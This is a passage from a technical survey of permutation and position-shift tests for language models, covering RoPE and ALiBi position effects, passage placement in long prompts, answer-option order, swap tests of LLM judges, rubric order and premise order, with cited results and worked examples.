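Here aᵢⱼ(Δ) is the weight that token i gives to token j when every identifier is shifted by Δ, L is the number of tokens, and h runs over all attention heads in all layers. Because of the mask, only token j and the L − j tokens after it can attend to token j. The formula therefore averages the change in attention that each token receives, then adds up these averages.

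Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has a single head. The first token can only attend to itself, so its weight is 1 at both shifts. The second token splits its attention 60% to 40% at one shift and 57% to 43% at the other. Attention to the first token changes by 0 for the first token and 0.03 for the second, an average of 0.015. Attention to the second token changes by 0.03, so D is 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.045. In a real model, D is a sum over thousands of tokens and about a thousand heads, so it is not a percentage, and values from models of different sizes are not comparable.

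Wang and colleagues averaged D over 50 texts of 4,096 tokens, comparing a shift of 16 with shifts between 0 and 2,000. The shift affected attention only in BFloat16. The effect was much smaller when they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, so training had amplified it.

Most of the change came from attention to the first token. Without that token, the symmetry stayed almost intact across the rest of the text. In tests on texts of 64 to 8,192 tokens, the first token's attention logits changed more between shifts of 0 and 16 as the text got longer. The researchers compared logits instead of attention weights because the weights depend on how many tokens share the attention. They suspect a link with attention sinks but left this for later work. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first one, that receive a large share of a trained model's attention regardless of their meaning.

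A position-shift test on a few short sentences could therefore miss the problem. A better test includes texts close in length to the inputs people will give the model, and records the change in attention to the first token separately.

### Whether the answers change too

A change in attention doesn't necessarily change an answer. The clearest figures on answers come from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shifted all position identifiers of 33 public models. In Float32, a shift of 256 lowered accuracy by up to 52 percentage points in models with absolute positions, but changed it by at most 0.03 points in models with RoPE or ALiBi. Such shifts can happen by accident, for example when software pads the front of a short input and counts the padding as positions.

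The researchers found the same contrast in attention. In four models with absolute positions, the largest change in a first-layer attention score was between 42% and 119% of the largest score. In four RoPE models, calculated in the even more precise Float64 format, the largest change was practically zero. These results confirm the theory for high-precision arithmetic, but they don't show how much answers change in BFloat16.

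In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted three short sentences, including "The capital of France is", by up to 10 positions in Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi 3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They describe the effect on the next-word probabilities as negligible. The predictions did change when they stretched or compressed the sentences, which alters the distances between tokens, so their measurements could detect a change. But with such short texts and small shifts, the study can't rule out an effect in long texts, where Wang and colleagues found the largest changes in attention.

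Marro and colleagues also shifted the same sentences in GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions. Its probabilities changed more, but its top prediction stayed the same for moderate shifts. An example by Sinha and colleagues seems to contradict this result. In their example, GPT-2 Medium completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" before a shift of about 10 positions and with "the" after it. But their code added two special tokens to the shifted version only, so the shift may not have caused the change. Using the same special tokens in both versions would avoid this problem.

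Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about answers in BFloat16. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on long windows that each contained several documents, and blocked attention between the documents. In one version, the position identifiers continued from one document to the next, and in the other they restarted at 1 for each document. With exact arithmetic, the two versions should give identical models. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, restarting the identifiers gave a higher score in 14 of 17 comparisons, with differences ranging from −0.5 to +2.5 points. These are small differences between training runs, and the 17 comparisons are not independent because the scores for different text lengths come from the same trained models. The experiment also compares models trained in different ways, not one model's answers at different shifts.

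The recall errors in *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* show that rounding positions can make an answer wrong. The model repeatedly dropped the last digit of a number, giving 741811 instead of 7418118. But the developers didn't test the same text with shifted position identifiers, so their result doesn't show how often a shift alone would change an answer.

Anyone with an open-weight model could run a simple, direct test. They would ask the same questions about long texts at several shifts, in both BFloat16 and Float32, and compare how often the answers change with how often they change across repeated runs at a single shift.

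### Moving one passage in a long prompt

The best-known test of moving a passage within a prompt comes from *Lost in the Middle* by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages on related subjects, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage to different positions in the list and measured accuracy at each one. In a second task, the prompt was a long list of pairs of random codes, and the model had to give the partner of one code.

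Models of that time often did best when the relevant passage came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower with the passage in the worst position than in the best. In the worst cases, it was less accurate than when it was given no passages at all. Running the questions without passages is a useful control, because a model that can answer a question from memory can get it right wherever the passage is.

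If performance drops when the passage is in the middle, the test doesn't show why. Moving the passage simultaneously changes its distance from the question, the text before it and its neighbours. The model may also have learned from its training data that important information tends to come at the start or the end.

#### A failure that a position shift cannot reveal

ALiBi has a numerical problem that shows why passing one shift test is weak evidence of passing the other. It lowers the attention logit in proportion to distance, and softmax then takes the exponential of the result. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) found in *When Attention Goes Blind* that at long distances this exponential becomes too small for the number format, so the computer stores it as zero. The affected head then can't use the distant token. For the head with the steepest slope in a common configuration, this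 happens at a distance of about 124 tokens. At a distance of 2,048 tokens, it affects about 37% of the attention weights.

A position-shift test can't detect this, because all distances stay the same and the same weights are zero in both versions. Moving a passage away from the question can reveal it. Schröder and colleagues placed a secret phrase at increasing distances from the question that asked for it. In one task the phrase came first and meaningless filler followed, and in the other it was hidden in a real document. They scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, where 1 means perfect recall at every distance. The three models date from 2022 and 2023 and have training windows of 2,048 tokens:

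| Model | Filler, within the window | Filler, beyond it | Document, within the window | Document, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| MPT 7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

A model that scores perfectly with filler may still fail to find the same phrase in a real document. The scores beyond the window combine two difficulties, lost attention weights and texts longer than any in training. To separate them, the researchers trained small models of 148 million parameters. Replacing the distance in ALiBi with its logarithm prevents the loss of attention weights at any realistic length. This change raised the filler score beyond the window from 0.08 to 0.77, but reduced the document score within the window from 0.68 to 0.41, so lost weights can't be the only reason for poor recall.

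In the same experiment, a RoPE model scored 0.64 with filler and 0.28 with documents within the window, both lower than ordinary ALiBi's scores. RoPE's guarantee for position shifts evidently didn't help this model find a phrase regardless of its position. The models were too small and had too little training to support a general comparison of the two methods.

#### Measuring accuracy by position on a current model

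Neither the results from 2023 nor those for small ALiBi models tell a tester what to expect from a current model with a far longer context window. The audit by Paruchuri and colleagues from May 2026 is more recent, but it reordered all the passages at once, so it doesn't show which places are the worst. To find out, a tester has to move one passage at a time:

1. Choose questions that the model usually gets wrong without the passage and right when it is the only passage.
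2. Choose the other passages for each question, check that none contains the answer, and fix their order.
3. Keep the total length and the place of the question constant.
4. Put the relevant passage in several places chosen in advance, such as 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th out of 20.
5. Use every question at every place, and repeat one arrangement several times as a same-order control.

The third step separates the effects of position and length. If the tester moves a passage away from the question by adding filler, as Schröder and colleagues did in their first task, the prompt also gets longer, and either change could lower accuracy. The fifth step matters because differences between places are often small. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the margin of error for each place is about 5.5 percentage points. Using the same questions at both places usually gives a more precise comparison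 than using separate sets.

Repeating the test at several total lengths is also useful, because a model may find a passage anywhere in a prompt of 10,000 tokens and still miss it in the middle of one with 200,000. Testers should report the prompt's length in tokens as well as the passage's position, because the middle of the longer prompt is much farther from the question.

### What a text-only interface allows

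A tester can run the moved-passage test through any interface that accepts text, because it only requires rearranging the prompt. The position-shift test requires control over the position identifiers, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. Sinha and colleagues set the identifiers directly in code that runs the model, which is possible with open-weight models.

Putting filler in front of the prompt shifts its positions, but the filler also takes a share of the attention. If the answer changes, the tester can't tell whether the new positions or the extra tokens were responsible. The provider may also add hidden instructions in front of the prompt, in which case the tester doesn't know the original positions.

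With an open-weight model, the tester should first check that the software uses the position identifiers it receives. If it ignores them, every shift gives the same output, just as it would for a RoPE model that passes the test perfectly. The tester can check this by shifting the identifiers of only the second half of the text. This changes the distance between the halves, so the output probabilities should change at least slightly. If they stay identical to the last digit, the software has probably ignored the new identifiers, which would make the position-shift test invalid.

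## Permutation tests on answer options and judged pairs

Like moving a passage, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question only requires editing the prompt. A similar test for a judge model, which decides which of two answers to a question is better, is to swap the answers. In a multiple-choice question, the correct option is correct wherever it appears, so a model that picks a different option after the reordering has made at least one error. Two judged answers may be equally good, so a changed verdict is harder to interpret.

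### Letters, places and contents

The option-order test goes back to two papers from 2023. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, showed that reordering the options substantially changed models' performance. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced RStd and looked for the source of the bias.

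A model that picks B too often may favour the letter B or the second place in the list. The usual design moves the contents and leaves the letters where they are. It can't tell these two preferences apart, because B always comes second. To separate them, the tester has to move the letters as well, either together with the contents or alone. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer the planet question in each design:

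| Lines of the question | Always picks Jupiter | Always picks the letter B | Always picks the second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus, D. Saturn | B | B | B |
| Contents moved: A. Saturn, B. Mars, C. Jupiter, D. Venus | C | B | B |
| Whole lines moved: D. Saturn, A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus | B | B | A |
| Letters moved: D. Mars, A. Jupiter, B. Venus, C. Saturn | A | B | A |

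Each of the three changes leaves two of the models indistinguishable, but any two changes together distinguish all three.

Option letters out of alphabetical order look odd, and a model may do worse for that reason alone. Zheng and colleagues also tried removing the letters. If the bias came only from the options' positions, removing the letters would not change it. According to Hanna and Feng, the bias shrank, which suggests that the letters were part of the cause. But accuracy usually fell too, so removing the letters changed more than the bias.

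In a related comparison, Hanna and Feng kept the option letters but had the model reply with the text of its choice, which software then matched to the options. Flip rates on MMLU fell only a little, from 20.3% to 16.9% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 54.7% to 51.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A habit of writing a particular letter can't directly cause the remaining flips, so most of the instability probably has another source. However, the letters were still in the prompt, and the models may have favoured the text next to one of them.

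### Four models on two benchmarks

Hanna and Feng tested two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, 20 from each of its 57 subjects, and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. They asked each question at temperature 0 in every rotation of its answer options, keeping the letters fixed. The models answered either with only a letter or after brief written reasoning. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for direct answers and the figure after it is for answers with reasoning. Accuracy is for the original option order only.

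| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 81.8 → 89.1 | 20.3 → 13.1 | 2.02 → 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 84.5 → 86.8 | 22.5 → 21.3 | 0.42 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 74.3 → 75.3 | 31.2 → 33.8 | 2.29 → 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 59.1 → 65.6 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 5.56 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | 95.8 → 96.2 | 6.1 → 3.8 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
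| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | 94.5 → 94.3 | 8.4 → 11.0 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 89.4 → 91.0 | 14.2 → 14.9 | 0.89 → 2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 77.2 → 83.6 | 30.0 → 31.2 | 2.26 → 1.36 |

Accuracy measured in a single order can overstate how reliably a model answers correctly. When Llama answered MMLU questions directly, it got 59.1% right in the original order but gave the same answer in all four orders on only 45.3%. So on at least about 14% of the questions, it was right in the original order and wrong in at least one other.

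Reasoning reduced Llama's RStd on MMLU from 5.56 to 0.81 but barely changed its flip rate, and that small change could easily be due to chance. With reasoning, Llama was about equally accurate wherever the correct option was placed, yet its answers to individual questions still changed with the order. A tester who looked only at RStd would have wrongly concluded that reasoning had made the model stable. Even without reasoning, Claude had an RStd of only 0.42 on MMLU, but more than a fifth of its answers flipped.

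Order probably didn't cause all of these flips. Hanna and Feng repeated unchanged inputs for only 100 questions per benchmark, in four of their ten conditions, and they warn that the providers' servers may have caused some of the variation. They also used only one set of prompts, and nearly all the questions had four options. Their figures don't show how larger models would do, or how any model would do with ten options.

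### Easy questions hide position bias

All four models flipped far less on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU, but this doesn't mean that option order matters less in science questions. A question can flip only if the model answers it wrong in at least one ordering. If a model is right in 98% of all runs over four rotations, its flip rate can't exceed 8%, which it reaches only if every error falls on a different question.

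When the models answered directly, their flip rates were 1.1 to 1.5 times their error rates in the original order on MMLU, and 1.3 to 1.5 times on ARC-Challenge. So relative to their error rates, they were about as unstable on the easy benchmark as on the hard one.

RStd also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose two models choose A on every question they can't answer. The weaker model can answer 40% of the questions and the stronger one 96%. Both score 100% when the correct option is at A, but they score 40% and 96% when it is elsewhere. The weaker model therefore has an RStd of 26 points and the stronger one 1.7, despite the same preference for A. If the stronger model chose A on only some of the questions it couldn't answer, chance variation could easily hide the preference.

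Harder questions make such a habit easier to find. If none are available, the tester can take the questions that the model got wrong in at least one rotation and count how often it chose each place. A model with no preference would choose all four about equally often. The two models in the example choose A every time on these questions, so the count shows the habit equally clearly in both.

### Flips when matching an answer to the options

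The order of the options could affect how a model works out its answer or how it finds that answer in the list. Hanna and Feng used a two-stage method to isolate the effect on finding the answer. The model first answered the question without seeing any options. In a second request, it was given this answer and the options and had to choose the closest match. They reused the same first answer for every rotation of the options, so any flip must have come from the matching.

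On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 12.6% of questions with this method, compared with 20.3% when it answered directly. Its accuracy barely changed. Llama still flipped on 49.4% of questions, even though it only had to match a fixed answer to an option, and its RStd rose from 5.56 to 8.81. Some of the first answers probably fitted none of the options well, which would leave the choice open. Llama's direct and two-stage answers came from different server deployments, so that comparison is less reliable than the others.

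Hanna and Feng replaced the second request with software that compared the texts. The software chose the same option in every order, but accuracy on MMLU fell to between 37% and 47%. Order also becomes irrelevant if the model rates each option without seeing the others, but this improved on direct answers in only three of eight comparisons. Rating options separately worked particularly badly for questions with options such as "all of the above". On the 78 such questions in MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8%, compared with 75.6% when it saw the whole list.

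### The expected rule for a judge

A judge's verdict can be written as J(Q, A, B), where Q is the question and A and B are the two answers in the order in which the judge reads them. The value is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer, −1 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, require that

J(Q, A, B) = −J(Q, B, A)

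This is an equivariance test, because swapping the answers should reverse the sign of the verdict. A judge that always prefers the first answer returns 1 in both orders when it should return −1 in the second, so it fails on every pair.

| Judge | A first | B first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 1 | −1 | Pass |
| Always prefers the first answer | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Always declares a tie | 0 | 0 | Pass |
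| Prefers A when it comes first, otherwise declares a tie | 1 | 0 | Fail |

A judge that calls every pair a tie passes every permutation test but is useless. The tester therefore also needs some pairs in which one answer is clearly better, to check that the judge picks it.

Chance can also make a judge fail, but there is a limit to how often. If a judge has no position preference, the probabilities of "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" are the same in both orders. Two independent verdicts then disagree at most two thirds of the time, which happens when all three outcomes are equally likely. If the judge can't declare ties, the limit is one half. A failure rate clearly above the limit is therefore evidence of position preference, even without a same-order control. Feng and colleagues found such a rate for Llama-3-8B, which failed on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs. A rate below the limit could come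 from position preference, chance or both.

### Swap tests of judge models

Feng and colleagues collected 650 questions and six answers to each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which took 19,500 judgments. In the easier set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. The researchers tested 13 judges from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often seven of them broke the rule:

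| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

These failures include chance variation, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. The researchers repeated the whole test ten times with two judges and found that the overall scores hardly changed. This shows that the averages are reliable, but not that the individual verdicts are, since a judge that tossed a coin for each of the 9,750 pairs would also get nearly the same overall score every time.

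The researchers gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, who broke the rule on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. But different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and don't measure how often one person would change a verdict after a swap.

More recent judges fail too. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers that contained an advertisement. The two versions in each pair differed only in the advertisement's position and small adjustments to its wording. The judges compared them on six points, such as which version read more naturally and which made the advertisement easier to notice. They could choose either version or a tie, and a tie had to remain a tie after the swap. On average the judges failed in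 31.4% of comparisons, and the best judge failed in 24.4%.

Ai and colleagues describe this as judges reversing about a quarter or more of their decisions. That is too strong, because their measure also counts changes between a tie and a preference. Someone choosing a judge would want separate figures for reversals and for changes involving a tie, since a judge that wavers between "A is better" and "tie" does less damage than one that picks whichever answer comes first.

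### Are the failures confined to nearly equal answers?

Defenders of judge models can reply that most failures occur when the answers are almost equally good, so the verdict matters little. Feng and colleagues' results support the first claim. All 13 judges failed more often on the harder set, many of them about three times as often. Some failures in the easier set may also involve close pairs, because its six sources included two similar Gemini models and two small Llama models.

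But failures would concentrate there with or without a preference for a place. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a model of judges that shows why:

logit p = s_A − s_B ± b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers A, and s_A and s_B represent how good the judge considers each answer. The term b is the judge's preference for the first position, which the formula adds when A comes first and subtracts when B does. A negative b means the judge prefers the second position.

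The table gives the probability that such a judge breaks the rule, assuming its two verdicts are independent and it can't declare a tie. If the scores differ by 3, a judge with no preference for either position would choose the better answer 95% of the time.

| | Equal answers (difference 0) | Clearly different answers (difference 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for a place (b = 0) | 50% | 9% |
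| Preference for the first place (b = 1) | 61% | 13% |

Both judges fail mostly on equal answers, so this pattern doesn't show whether a judge prefers one position. The direction of the failures is more informative. A judge without such a preference picks the answer shown first in both orders about as often as it picks the answer shown second in both. With b = 1 and equal answers, the judge picks the answer shown first both times in 88% of the failures. It is therefore useful to count the two kinds of failure separately.

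The reply's second claim, that little depends on these verdicts, is right for a single comparison but not for many. Suppose a judge compares two equally good systems on 1,000 questions and always reads system X's answers first. With b = 1, X wins about 73% of the comparisons. Judges also often have to compare close pairs, because developers use them to choose the best of several answers from one model or to reward better answers during training. Feng and colleagues built their harder set to resemble these uses.

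#### What ties add

If the tester allows ties, a judge that rates two answers as equal can return a tie, and it passes if it does so in both orders. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie when unsure, but some rarely did. GPT-5.4 chose a tie in fewer than 4% of the comparisons that human annotators had called ties, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 20% when the advertisement carried a label and 32% when it didn't. Near-equality therefore doesn't fully excuse the failures, because the judges could have chosen a tie and often didn't.

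If the tester forbids ties, the data lose information that no later analysis can recover. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example. Suppose annotators would choose A in 40% of cases, a tie in 20% and B in 40%. If they have to choose between A and B and split the ties evenly, the data show 50% for each. Annotators who never see a tie but choose A and B equally often would produce the same data.

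Zhang and colleagues map every verdict back to the original answers, with a tie remaining a tie, and then separate the judge's preference between the answers from its preference for a place. They give the three verdicts these probabilities:

- "A is better": proportional to exp(θ ± β)
- tie: proportional to exp(τ)
- "B is better": proportional to exp(−(θ ± β))

The sign is plus when A comes first and minus when it comes second. θ is the preference for A over B, β is the preference for the first place, and τ is the tendency to declare a tie. The log ratio of "A is better" to "B is better" is 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. τ cancels in the ratio, so ties don't affect the calculation.

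| | A is better | Tie | B is better | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 76.8% | 13.6% | 9.6% | 2.08 |
| B first | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Preference for a place removed | 60.6% | 18.0% | 21.4% | 1.04 |

In this example, θ and β are both 0.52. The judge prefers A, but it prefers the first position just as strongly, so the two preferences cancel out when B comes first. A tester who looked only at that order would think the judge had no preference between the answers, while one who looked only at the other order would overestimate its preference for A.

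Most judges return a verdict without probabilities, so the tester has to estimate β from many pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o mini on pairs of news summaries and found that order systematically affected its verdicts. Their method assumes that β is the same for every pair. A judge that favours the first position for long answers and the second for short ones could have a β near zero and still fail often.

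#### Estimating the preference without repeating a pair

Cai and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes estimate a preference for a place from data in which every pair appears in only one order. Suppose a judge has compared A with B, B with C and C with A many times, always with the first-named answer first. According to their formula, the three logits are:

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

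The scores cancel out, and only the preference for the first position remains. Researchers can therefore check old data from a comparison of several systems without running the judge again. The calculation assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single ranking. A judge that really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would appear to favour the first position. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem, and Cai and colleagues did so when they collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges.

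### The order of score options in a rubric

A judge can also grade a single text using a rubric, a list of possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question whose options are the scores, so reordering the list should not change the chosen score.

A rubric that always runs from 1 to 5 can't reveal a preference for a place. If most texts deserve a 4, even an unbiased judge will usually pick the fourth option. Xu and colleagues therefore used ten orders, the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score then stands in each place exactly twice, so an unbiased judge picks each place 20% of the time. Six open-weight judges graded 400 news summaries on four criteria, with these results:

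| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Given the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last, so a tester can't assume that judges generally prefer the first option, and can't correct all of them by the same amount. Model size doesn't predict the bias either. The larger GPT-OSS model was nearly unbiased, while the larger Gemma model was much more biased than the smaller one. The bias persisted with rubrics of two, three or nine scores.

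Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same prompt by their average scores over ten judgments. Depending on the judge and dataset, reordering the rubric changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Many of these answers probably had similar scores, so a small change in scores was enough to change which one ranked first.

Xu and colleagues found another order effect when a judge graded several criteria in one request, such as the coherence and fluency of a summary. The scores changed with the order of the criteria, even though the prompt contained no list of score options, possibly because a model writes its scores one after another and each can influence the next. A tester can check this by requesting a score for each criterion separately and comparing the results.

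### Does longer reasoning help?

Hanna and Feng found that reasoning clearly reduced flips for only one of their four models, GPT-4.1 mini, whose flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 9.7). The other three models' flip rates changed by less than 3 points on either benchmark, with more increases than decreases. Yet reasoning made three of the four models more accurate on both benchmarks, so higher accuracy with reasoning is not evidence of greater stability.

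The evidence on judges is somewhat more favourable. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found a gain in consistency from low to high, which they call minor. Having the judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced failures by 16%. Their explanation is that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

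Debate can also make a judge less consistent. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of the same model debate before giving a verdict, failures increased in three of four comparisons, including from 38.6% to 65.1% for Qwen3-4B on the harder set. The judge was still less consistent than it was without a debate when they reduced the number of rounds, changed the debaters' roles or let the debaters speak simultaneously.

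Long reasoning also creates more opportunities for random variation to change the outcome, so a model may flip more often with reasoning even if it has become less sensitive to order. To separate the two effects, the tester needs a same-order control for each reasoning setting. Subtracting a control without reasoning from a test with reasoning would count the extra random variation as an effect of order.

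## Permutation tests on premises, documents and examples

A tester can reorder other lists in a prompt besides the answer options. The expected answer is clearest for the members of a set, which have no order by definition, and nearly as clear for the premises of an argument. It is less clear for retrieved documents and worked examples, because their order can carry information.

### Membership of a listed set

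Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open-weight models questions such as "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?" They built the questions from 22 sets of four words or numbers. Each question asked about a member of the full set, a member they had removed, or an item that was never in it. They combined every order of the listed items with 2,880 ways of asking the question, some in English and some in Python code, which gave 8.7 million prompts per model.

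Overall accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. But even the larger models made some strange errors. Llama-3.3-70B gave the right answer when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but the wrong one when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

The models answered all but a few percent of the questions consistently across orders. Hergert and colleagues note that the inconsistent share is much higher than the error rate, and conclude that many sets have "adversarial" orders. But some gap is inevitable, because one wrong answer makes a question inconsistent. With 24 orders, an error rate of 0.5% could make up to 12% of questions inconsistent. Chance probably had little effect, since the models answered with one word and always chose the most likely token.

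Five of the seven models wrongly accepted the removed member more often than the outsider. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the removed member 1.5% of the time and the outsider 0.6% of the time. Testers can therefore make such an easy task harder by asking about something that seems to belong in the set but isn't listed.

### Premises of an argument

The premises "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A is true" together imply C. A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Reordering the premises doesn't change which situations those are, so the correct answer is invariant.

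The work needed to find the answer can still depend on the order. Someone who reads "A is true", "If A then B" and "If B then C" can derive B and then C in one pass. If the two rules are swapped, the reader has to return to "If B then C" after deriving B. With a chain of twelve rules in reverse order, a reader who only moves forwards through the list needs twelve passes.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this on four models from before 2025. They generated problems with 4 to 12 necessary rules, 200 problems for each number, and asked for a step-by-step proof. An answer counted as correct only if every step was valid. To control the order of the rules, they used Kendall's τ:

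τ = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the rules appear in the order in which the proof uses them, and −1 means exactly the reverse. Values near 0 mean that the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the share of correct proofs with twelve necessary rules:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
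| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best with the rules in proof order. Reversing the order lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, and the two weakest models lost more than 40 points on some shorter proofs. The models often applied the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they invented the fact it required. PaLM 2-L invented facts this way in 8.5% of its answers with proof order and 30% with reverse order. Adding five or ten irrelevant rules further lowered the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L and widened the gaps between orders.

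These drops overstate a model's sensitivity to order, because proof order reveals the plan of the proof and part of each drop comes from losing that hint. To measure order sensitivity alone, a tester can use several random orders and report all-orders accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 school maths problems, each in an original and a reordered version. They kept the last sentence in place, reordered the others, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem then mentions that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The loss came before everything he did at home, so he ends up with 240 bills. All four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, solved the original version but failed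 this one. One wrong solution subtracted the 10 bills at the end and arrived at 290.

| Model | Original problems | Reordered problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

The drops on R-GSM are probably larger than random reordering would cause. To help with the rewriting, the researchers used software that tried one order after another until a model failed, and they could use that order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

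### Reordered facts and newer reasoning models

The logic problems are easy to generate, so a tester can repeat that experiment on a current model, with longer proofs if twelve rules are too easy. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on seven newer models, some built for reasoning: Hermes-4 (70B and 405B), Qwen3 (30B and 235B), DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss (20B and 120B). They changed 19 science and maths problems in several ways, including reordering independent facts.

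The researchers used an embedding model to score each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, with a maximum score of 1, instead of marking it right or wrong. Compared with the original problems, reordering the facts lowered the average score by 0.171 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.270 for gpt-oss-20b. The smaller Qwen3 model was the most stable across all the changes.

These figures don't show how often reordering changed an answer, because a solution with one wrong number can closely resemble the reference, while a correct solution by another method may not. The models could also write at most 1,024 tokens, so a reasoning model may have reached the limit before it finished. Each version of the 19 problems was run only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so chance could have affected the results a lot. Running every version several times and comparing only the final answers would avoid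 most of these weaknesses.

De Zarzà and colleagues also claim that larger models within a family are less stable, but in their gpt-oss results the larger model was more stable. Across all the changes, the score moved by less than 0.05 in 64.5% of cases for the 120B model and 27.0% for the 20B model.

### Documents that an answer must combine

A model that answers from retrieved documents often needs more than one. Suppose one document names Ana Ruiz as the director of a film, another gives her home town as Quito, and the question asks for the director's home town. As with premises, the order of the documents doesn't change the correct answer. But because of the causal mask, the model can link Ruiz to the film while it processes the document about her home town only if the film document comes first.

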